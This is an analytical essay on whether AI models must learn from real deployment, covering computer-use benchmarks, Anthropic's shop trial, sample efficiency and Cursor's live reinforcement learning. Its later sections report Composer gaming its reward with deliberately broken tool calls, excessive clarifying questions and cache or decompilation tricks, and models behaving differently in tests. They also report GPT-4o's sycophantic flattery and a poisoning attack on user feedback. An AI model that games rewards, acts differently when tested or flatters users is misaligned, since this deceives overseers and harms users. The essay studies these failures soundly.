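Many jobs include both work that can be practised in simulation and work that needs the real world. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark in which a model gets a detailed brief and several documents, and scores zero on the main measure if it invents a citation. OpenAI says its new model passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. A developer can repeat an exercise like this as often as it likes, but it can't do that with persuading a particular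 judge. This distinction is therefore better for sorting parts of jobs than whole jobs.

### Computer use as a test of the argument

Computer use is a good test of Patel's argument because developers can, with effort, make it repeatable. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on an older benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, and according to *cua-speedrun* (2026), several developers report scores above the human level. But a typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person only about two minutes.

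In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published *OSWorld 2.0*, a much harder set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim expenses through an old company portal. It must find the right amount on messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best agent, Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

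The same run earned a partial score of 54.8%. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI explains that an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. An expense claim for the wrong amount could therefore earn most of the partial credit, although an employer would reject it. The completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to the partial score, so the other 79.4% of tasks contributed 34.2 points. This means the agent passed an average of about 43% of the checkpoints in the tasks it failed.

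Developers have mostly advertised partial scores since then. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This should be compared with the earlier partial score of 54.8%, because comparing it with 20.6% would wrongly suggest more than a threefold improvement. Even the comparison with 54.8% is only approximate. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. OpenAI's figure covers only a subset of "offline" tasks, and Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for its run of Fable 5.1.

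The results for Claude Opus 5 alone show how much the set-up matters. The table draws on Steel.dev, Anthropic figures that the software company Vellum republished, and a comparison in *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

| Model and run | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, run by the benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Opus 5, run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark | 68.3% | 31.4% |
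| Opus 5, 82 offline tasks | 70.2% | 34.7% |
| Opus 5, Anthropic's figures for the August tasks | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Fable 5.1, Anthropic's figures for the August tasks | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks | 72.6% | Not published |

Full completion has probably risen from about 20% to between 30% and 40% within a few months. This fast rise fits Patel's expectation that models would improve at computer use once somebody had built copies of websites for them to train on. The benchmark runs on 31 copied websites. Its designers avoided live sites for much the same reasons he gives: layouts change, sites block bots, and nobody can restore an account to its earlier state. The scores can't prove his explanation, though, because developers don't publish how many copied websites they trained on. The scores also don't show how well the same agents would do on the live sites.

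*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct hint, from tests of nine models on 300 tasks across six platforms. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 68.5% against 77.3% for people. (These tasks take a person a little over three minutes on average, so the score isn't comparable with those on OSWorld 2.0.) The three frontier models all beat people on Linux, but the best results on macOS and iOS were about 26 and 34 points below the human level. Linux is also the easiest of these systems to copy and reset, while macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. Patel's argument predicts this pattern, but it may have other causes. Phones have awkward controls such as picker wheels, and developers have had years of Linux benchmarks to aim at.

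Shen and colleagues also had to write 18 applications, including a bank, a shop and a ride-hailing service, and 180 of the 300 tasks depend on them. The work is laborious, as Patel says, but a research team can do it.

Agents' remaining mistakes come more from losing track of a job than from clicking. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents forget constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask, and don't check their work. A developer could simulate much of what agents need to practise here, since the benchmark already includes a simulated user and messages that arrive midway through a task. Agents will therefore probably keep getting better at using computers without much help from live use.

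Reliable agents are still arriving later than some people expected. In 2025, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had expected computer use to be a little better by then, but he called the delay temporary. He and his colleague Trenton Bricken forecast that users would be able to hand their taxes to an AI by the end of 2026. An agent that finishes about four in ten jobs of an hour or two isn't close to that yet.

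### A model in charge of a real shop

Running a business fails Patel's test on almost every count. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, searched the web for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Claude kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window.

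The shop lost money. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

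In that relapse, the model failed to learn on the job even though it had received the right feedback and had somewhere to write it down. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped losing money, although customers could still trick them. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so the improvement doesn't show that any of the models had learned from running the shop. Such evidence also accumulates slowly, because a month of trading counts as one attempt.

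### The dilemma of December 2025

Developers pay an industry of suppliers to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In December 2025, Patel argued that this spending is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is near. If models will soon learn on the job, teaching them one skill at a time is pointless, just as nobody makes new employees rehearse every program they might need. If models won't soon learn on the job, AGI isn't near, because most jobs depend on small, local skills that nobody will build an environment for.

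Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees, but they would need one training pipeline for the way that particular lab prepares its slides and another for the biologist's next small task, while a human assistant could learn both without either.

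The first objection Patel considers is that teaching a skill once, before release, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The second is that developers only need to teach models enough skills to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn. He finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that a developer with this plan would have no reason to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

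The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it assumes that models either can or can't learn on the job. Patel himself expects this ability to arrive gradually, with a first version within about a year and human-level learning 5 to 10 years later. A developer that shares this view can sensibly build Excel environments now, sell the resulting agent for several years, and work on better learning in the meantime. The spending is also weak evidence of what developers expect. A reader's comment under the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that OpenAI may have hired former bankers to produce training data because it wanted a specialised product for customers who pay well.

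Another comment there goes further and suggests that skill-by-skill training could teach models to learn. A model that has practised in enough different environments may pick up a general method for coping with unfamiliar ones, which researchers call meta-learning. The commenter proposes testing this by checking whether models trained on more environments pick up new tasks faster after release, without further training.

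A developer could test this fairly by training three versions of one base model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, with the same total number of attempts. Each version would then repeatedly try a kind of work that none of them had met, such as using a program released after training, while keeping notes. The developer would compare how quickly the scores rise from one attempt to the next, rather than the starting scores, because a version with broader training might simply know more at the start. If scores rise faster in the versions with more varied training, the laboratories' bet is working. If all three improve at the same speed, Patel is right that skill-by-skill training mainly adds skills.

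No developer seems to have published such a comparison, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account from Mechanize, a company that sells environments, of one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. Such narrow repairs would be less necessary if training carried over widely. Patel mentions a remark by Amodei that models can get worse on texts longer than those they trained on. Patel takes this as a sign that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

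Zhu and colleagues found that current models can teach themselves something about unfamiliar software without changing any weights. In their system, one agent invents practice tasks, another attempts them and keeps notes, and a third checks the results. With the notes, the system completed 35 of the 82 offline OSWorld 2.0 tasks, up from 31, and 34 of the 67 tasks on a second benchmark, up from 33. These gains are small, and the practice was aimed at the test tasks themselves. The experiment doesn't compare models with more and less varied training, so it can't settle the argument about meta-learning.

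### Sample efficiency

The dilemma arises from the low sample efficiency of models, which learn much less than people from each attempt. Transformer illustrates the gap with driving. Florida requires a learner to log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's real mileage is about 130,000 times greater. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Waymo covered many of its miles carrying passengers after the system could already drive, and the learner has spent about sixteen years watching the world. Patel gives a more extreme figure for language models, which he says learn about a millionth as much from each training example as people do.

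Sample efficiency also determines where Patel's line between skills falls. A learner that needs 1,600 attempts to notice a useful habit can't learn from court cases, but one that needs five can. Better sample efficiency would therefore make more real-world skills learnable without anyone having to build a simulator.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks this will happen gradually. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he also blames models' poor judgement of their own work. That judgement has to stay reliable even when training pushes the model to exploit any error in it. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes, which offers some support for his diagnosis.

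Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while developers would soon be doing training runs of 10^27, about 3,300 times as many. If a model learned as much as a person from each experience with no more computing, one such run would contain thousands of lifetimes of learning, and the model would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He concludes that either models will remain less sample-efficient than people or efficient learning will take far more computing per example. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, but even if his is a hundred times too low, the run would still amount to about 33 lifetimes.

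The comparison suggests that a lack of computing power isn't what keeps models from learning like people. It doesn't show when somebody will find a better method, and a difference of degree can take a long time to close. If models are a million times less efficient in training, the gap would take about 20 years to close if it halved every year, or six if it shrank tenfold every year. Reed doubts that the record supports fast progress here, because much of the past improvement per unit of computing seems to have come from better data.

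Greenblatt thinks developers can reach very high performance despite poor sample efficiency by having models build their own environments, spending heavily on computing where feedback is scarce, and training once for many users. He thinks this approach will probably automate AI research before models match the best human learners.

### Whether only the real world supplies new problems

Reed makes a stronger claim than Patel. He thinks nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of them, and that the only source is slow, costly interaction with the real world. Sample efficiency doesn't help a model that has no samples to learn from. For most work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job step by step. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. Coding is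 the main exception because the code programmers left behind is the work itself.

He gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. The first is that developers can't tell whether a simulated skill is real without access to the real thing, so a model may only become good at the test. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and it gives his essay its title. The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so some of the information about a product doesn't exist until it reaches the market, and even a perfect simulator couldn't contain that information beforehand.

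Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation it has to keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Both have a stake in this view, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. They argue persuasively that agents need to keep adapting, but people also know only a small part of the world and manage by learning the part in front of them. A model that adapted well enough within a session might do the same, so the argument leaves open where a model should store what it learns.

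People often cite *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) in support of learning from deployment. The essay predicts that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas earlier models learned from human data. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces this idea to Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with a lot of computing power beat human insight. But the experience doesn't have to come from customers. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which the article mentions as a success of reinforcement learning, gained much of its experience by playing against itself inside a data centre. Agents could therefore get most of their experience from simulators, so the prediction is compatible with either path.

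Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to Reed's claim in its general form. Mathematicians find new problems inside mathematics, and a program can check a formal proof without customer feedback. OpenAI's recent mathematics results show how far a system can get in such a field. In coding, developers can similarly turn any well-tested program into new exercises, as Cursor does by deleting features, and METR measured its fast-growing time horizons mostly on software tasks.

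Reed can accept most of this, since he treats coding as an exception and could say the same of mathematics. This leaves him with a narrower claim, that fields where people's reactions decide what counts as success have no internal source of problems. These fields include politics, sales, management, much of law and part of software. Reed notes that maintainers of the programs in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real coding tasks, would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model can practise passing the tests indefinitely, but it needs feedback from the maintainers to learn what else they want.

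## Improving a live product from its users' feedback, and how that goes wrong

Programmers give a coding model this kind of feedback all day by keeping, rewriting or deleting the code it produces. In March 2026, Cursor explained how it trains its coding agent, Composer, on these reactions, a method it calls "real-time RL". Few companies have described training a large commercial model this way in as much detail, but most of the evidence that it works comes from Cursor itself.

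### One round of the loop

Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, runs a few commands and changes the code. The programmer may keep the change, undo it, or write back that the bug is still there. The editor records what happens and sends it to Cursor, which converts it into a reward for the agent's actions. Most sessions are still short, so Jackson and colleagues get this feedback within an hour of the agent's edit.

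Cursor pools billions of tokens from such sessions, adjusts the model's weights, and tests and releases the new checkpoint, all within about five hours. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from Cursor's own engineers' coding sessions.

Cursor keeps most of the reward secret. It has said that part of the reward depends on the agent's edits, and that it looks for signs of whether a user was happy with a result. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, declined to discuss the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

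### What a simple reward teaches

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a much smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward. The model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

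0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.35, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so showing nothing scores better. In general, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection makes t the threshold for showing a suggestion. Cursor can therefore decide how much interruption programmers will tolerate and set the two rewards to match. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

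Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. The version that Cursor trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times as many suggestions as before, so nearly all of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if they had accepted 30% of the old version's suggestions, then for every 100 it made, the new version would have made 79. Programmers would still have accepted about 30, but they would have rejected 49 instead of 70. Fewer unwanted suggestions are a real improvement in a tool that constantly interrupts people, but these figures don't show that Tab got better at writing code.

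### Why the data have to be fresh

To improve the reward, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to doing it, R is the reward and J is the average reward. ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights. Each action changes the weights to make that action more likely if it was rewarded and less likely if it was penalised, and E means that the developer averages these changes.

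The average has to be over actions that the current model takes. Suppose Tab keeps suggesting import statements that programmers reject, and one update mostly fixes this. If Cursor trained on the same log again, the old rejections would keep pushing the model away from import statements, and it might stop offering even the ones people want. Data from the updated model would show that the problem was nearly gone. Such data are "on-policy", meaning they come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that had already stopped helping.

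Getting on-policy data from customers requires releasing each version to them. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. Each round would then cover 25 to 33 million requests, though many of them would have led to no suggestion.

### Why the batches have to be large

In a simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies computing infrastructure for Cursor's training, points out that a real user gives the model only one attempt. Its result depends on the model's behaviour, but also on how hard the task is and how patient the user is.

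Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Repeated attempts at the same task have a variance (a measure of how much chance scatters the results) of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the live loop, which gets single attempts at a mixture of tasks, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The data needed for a given precision grow in proportion to the variance, so the live loop needs nearly three times as many attempts, even before allowing for the variation that users' moods add to their feedback.

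Collecting so much on-policy data also wastes hardware. In simulated RL, Cursor keeps its chips busy by training on slightly old attempts while new ones are still running. In the live loop, the training chips sit idle while they wait for data from customers, which is why Cassano calls the method "pretty inefficient" currently. Live experiments are also riskier than simulated ones, because an odd attempt spoils a user's work instead of just wasting computing time.

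### The gains, and how many users it takes to see them

Cursor used an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, to measure the loop's effect on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or the starting values. The three results may also not be independent, since people probably complain less when they get answers sooner.

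We can estimate how much data a gain of this size requires. Assume that 70% of edits persisted before the change, that the 2.28% is a relative gain, and that all interactions are independent. The rate then rises from 70% to about 71.6%. The usual formula for the number of interactions in each of the two groups is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 13,000 interactions per group. Detecting a relative gain of 0.1%, from 70% to 70.07%, takes about 6.7 million per group, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the data needed.

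The next table assumes 20 interactions per user per day, divided equally between the two groups.

| Users | Time to detect a 2.28% gain | Time to detect a 0.1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 days | 18 years |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 67 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2 minutes | 16 hours |

Real tests take longer, because interactions with the same person resemble each other. If each user contributes 50 interactions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test needs 5.9 times as many interactions, or about 75,000 per group for the larger gain. A developer would also run any test for at least several days, since people work differently at weekends.

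A firm with 100 users can still find large faults. It can detect an improvement from 70% to 80% after about 290 interactions per group, which it collects in a few hours. But it can't refine a model through hundreds of tiny steps, because it can't tell which steps helped. Learning from deployment as Cursor does therefore favours companies that already have a very popular product. A small firm could instead buy a model from a supplier that pools feedback from many customers, or train one in simulation, where it can run as many attempts as it can pay for.

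Longer tasks will make the shortage worse. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. If a user's 20 short requests a day become two long ones, detecting the 0.1% gain with a million users takes nearly a week instead of 16 hours. They also expect clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished piece of work, and this should make up for some of the loss. Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the rounds again.

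### How much of Composer came from the loop

Composer was capable mainly for reasons other than its users' feedback. Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 compares the model with its two predecessors and its base model, Kimi K2.5. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, which Cursor measured with its own tools.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
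| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Cursor's training added 25 points to Kimi's score on CursorBench. According to the main text of the report, the gain came from further pretraining and simulated RL, and no training on live users is described there. Cassano says Cursor was also running the live loop, so it may have contributed a little. On the public benchmarks, Kimi did about as well before Cursor's training as Composer 1.5, so switching to a better base model improved Cursor's scores on them about as much as all its earlier work had.

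Cursor's computing budget also points to scaling. In The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. For the earlier Composer 1.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. The score on CursorBench rose by about six points.

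Simulated RL taught Composer to reason and to use its tools. The live loop could not have done this because, as Cassano and Patel both point out, people won't use a model until it is good. Dzhulgakov compares the live loop to "the cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will one day make a large contribution.

Cursor's later announcements don't show real-time RL taking a larger role in training. As with Composer 2.5, the training account in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* does not mention it. The account describes a longer training run, data generated by earlier models, and RL on a wide range of agent tasks. Cursor says that the next version, Grok 4.7, uses a larger base and a longer run on harder tasks. The live loop may still be helping, since a company may keep quiet about a method that gives it an advantage. But Cursor has published no A/B results from Composer's loop since March that would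 reveal a trend.

Cursor also used records of real use to train Grok 4.5 in 2026, together with SpaceXAI, the AI division of its new owner. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* says the training data included trillions of tokens of developers' sessions with agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI presented the model mainly as a tool for coding and agent work. The session records went into a large training run before release, so the company was using deployment data to scale. This might matter more than the five-hour loop, but Cursor has not said how much the data improved the model.

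### Learning from what users write

A user's decision to accept or reject an edit gives the model very little information. If the user corrects the edit, the corrected code also shows what the model should have written. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model on such corrections at the Chinese company Tencent. The product had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests per day.

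When the model receives a request, Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor. It then tracks what appears between them while the programmer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats the code now between them as the correct answer. A larger language model shortens this code to the part that would have been useful at the time of the request, and further checks remove faulty or sensitive code. Dong and colleagues then train the original model to produce the remaining answers. This is supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, because the model learns to imitate a correct example instead of receiving a score.

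Users accepted 25.7% of suggestions from the model Tencent had trained on ordinary data. Over five months of improvements to Echo, the rate rose to 35.7%. Among users outside Tencent, it rose from about 25% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than one company's habits.

Part of the rise in the acceptance rate probably came from the model suggesting less code. The acceptance rate grew by 39%, but the share of all code that came from the model grew by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. If programmers produced about the same amount of code overall, the model was offering roughly a fifth less code. This resembles the result for Tab, except that Echo also increased the amount of code that people kept.

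Dong and colleagues call the method an "inexhaustible data engine", but the five-month curve is weak evidence that more feedback would keep improving the model. They used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main training and spent the five months improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed them, so the curve mainly shows engineers getting better at using feedback. In a separate test on Python code, results measured by similarity to reference code did improve as the data grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

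The small dataset is the most encouraging part for smaller firms. Tencent's users made about 2.7 million requests a day, so 50,000 examples equal less than half an hour of traffic, though finding that many usable examples probably took many more requests. A firm with a few hundred users could not run Cursor's kind of loop, but it might still collect enough corrections in weeks.

Written complaints can serve a similar purpose. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes real conversations from a public collection called WildChat and shows the model the user's next message. The model can then work out how it should have answered, and training moves its original behaviour towards that answer. The method improved the model's scores on standard tests of following instructions without harming its other abilities. Cursor used a related technique in simulation to train Composer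 2.5. It inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model had made a mistake, and trained the model to act as if it had seen the hint. Unlike a single score for a session with hundreds of steps, a hint can show which step went wrong.

### Polite users and bad lessons

All these methods depend on reading people correctly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a system misreads them. Kongsilp had small models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights do simulated shopping and customer-service tasks by day, and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The experiment covered 127 of these "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year, with different judges.

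One judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version gave the highest score to a message in which the user thanked the assistant for trying and said they would look on their own. A later version still counted it as a success when users politely gave up, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after the first night of training. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models trained with this judge stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes, but their performance declined later.

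Even a quite accurate judge can pass on many bad lessons if the model usually fails. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of successes and 3% of failures. If the model succeeds at 10 out of 100 tasks, the judge accepts an average of 3 successes and 2.7 failures, so almost half of the lessons are wrong. If the model succeeds at 90 tasks, the judge accepts 27 successes and 0.3 failures, so only about 1% are wrong. This is another reason to make a model good before letting it learn from users. Across 97 of Kongsilp's two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among the lessons tended to end with worse results (rank correlation −0.81).

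In the customer-service tasks, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database, so they could not tell whether the agent had changed their booking or order. As a result, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The judge had read these reactions correctly, so a better reader of reactions would not solve the problem. The collapse rates may not carry over to a large product, since the models were small and the people simulated, but the same problem applies there because real customers often can't check an agent's work either.

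### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

False rewards can come from a company's own procedures as well as from misreading users. Composer learned two ways to earn them through Cursor's procedures, both similar to the option to stay silent that Cursor had deliberately given Tab.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded sessions with invalid calls from the training data, so a session with a broken call could never receive a negative reward. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded session counts as 0, a valid attempt with a success probability of p has an expected reward of 2p − 1. This is worse than the 0 for a broken call whenever p is below 50%. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

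The other case was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which a good programmer also does when a request is ambiguous. Composer received part of its reward for the edits it made and no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question instead of attempting a risky edit. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of sessions with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

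In both cases the training worked as designed, but the reward had a gap. Jackson and colleagues say a live system has more places for such gaps than a simulation, because the model can exploit the way Cursor collects the data, converts it into signals or calculates the reward.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The best-known failure of learning from users' reactions is the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. People soon complained that it praised almost anything they said, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

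OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked helpful on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so a model rewarded for their approval will tend to agree with them more.

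OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy, and it gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions. It later called that weighting the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

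This failure is more worrying than Composer's broken tool calls because the ratings accurately measured how much users liked the answers at the time. Somebody who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up today and lose money next year, and the rating system never records the loss.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor accepts that live training makes reward hacking more likely, but argues that the hacking is also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. In a live product, users who are trying to get work done will complain if the agent doesn't do it. The developer can then treat every attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

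Composer 2.5 provides some support for the first half of this argument. In one of its simulated tasks, it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Both tricks raised the score without teaching the intended skill. Cassano adds that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in the real product. Training on real customers' projects removes that difference.

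But Cursor also caught the tricks that appeared in simulation, by using AI agents to monitor the training. It caught the excess of clarifying questions because its staff were watching the editing rate, which they could also have done in a simulation. Users supplied the data that showed the pattern, but someone still had to choose the right number to watch.

Jackson and colleagues write that climbing the reward improves the model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and their argument depends on that condition. It is most plausible for faults that users notice quickly, such as code that won't run, and much less so for a security hole that nobody finds for a year. An edit containing such a hole may stay in the codebase as long as a good edit does, and so raise the measure on which Composer improved. GPT-4o shows that the argument can fail even for visible faults, if users enjoy them.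 Live feedback is a useful check on simulated training, but a developer still needs other tests for hidden defects and long-term harm.

### Deliberate attacks on the feedback

Users can also mislead a model on purpose. A few hostile accounts would hardly affect Composer's overall behaviour, because their feedback would be a tiny fraction of billions of tokens, but they could have much more influence over a rare topic. Suppose a round contains 10 million interactions, of which 200 involve an obscure software library. An attacker who adds 300 interactions that praise an unsafe way of using the library supplies 60% of the feedback about it but only 0.003% of the total, so overall scores would probably not change.

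A developer can limit each account's influence, leave out new accounts, and compare feedback from unrelated groups of customers. It can also reject unusual data. Dong and colleagues filter out malicious patterns and passwords left in code, and they give less weight to edits that have very low probability under a language model, such as large pasted blocks.

These filters work against the main reason for learning from deployment. Dong and colleagues value real use because it contains unusual, unpublished knowledge, but an expert's unusual solution can look much like an attacker's. They also worry that even an honest user's final code may be a temporary workaround rather than the best answer, and a model that imitates it will repeat it for everyone else.

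### Whose data a developer may use

The people who own the most informative feedback often don't want to share it. A bank's code may contain trade secrets, and a support conversation may contain a customer's medical details. Dong and colleagues say that extracting examples from live sessions requires rigorous anonymisation. Developers can remove names and passwords, but a program's structure can still reveal how a business works.

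A developer can't easily remove a user's session from a model after training on it. The developer can delete the stored copy, but the session's effect on the weights is mixed with the effects of millions of others. If a customer later withdraws permission, the developer may have to return to an older checkpoint and repeat all the training done since. Companies with confidential data therefore often refuse from the start to let developers train on it.

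Such refusals also distort the sample. If hospitals and banks opt out, the model learns the preferences of the hobbyists and start-ups that stay in. Adding more hobbyists and start-ups won't correct this. This bias weakens Patel's argument for pooling experience across the whole economy, since the pool is most likely to lack knowledge from the jobs with the most private knowledge.

A developer could instead train a separate version for each organisation. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring this, because coding habits differ between companies. Each customer's data would stay within its own version, but other customers wouldn't benefit from it, and each version could learn from only one organisation's feedback. Kongsilp studies models that could learn on a user's own device, so that the data never leave it. His results suggest that too few lessons cause trouble even when the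 lessons are correct. It then also matters where the developer stores the lessons and whether the model forgets older skills as it learns them.

### Testing a model that changes several times a day

A company that releases a new version every five hours releases about 1,750 a year. Automatic tests can keep up with that pace, but they will produce many false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless update, 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one test. The developer can make the tests more tolerant, but then harmful updates are more likely to pass.

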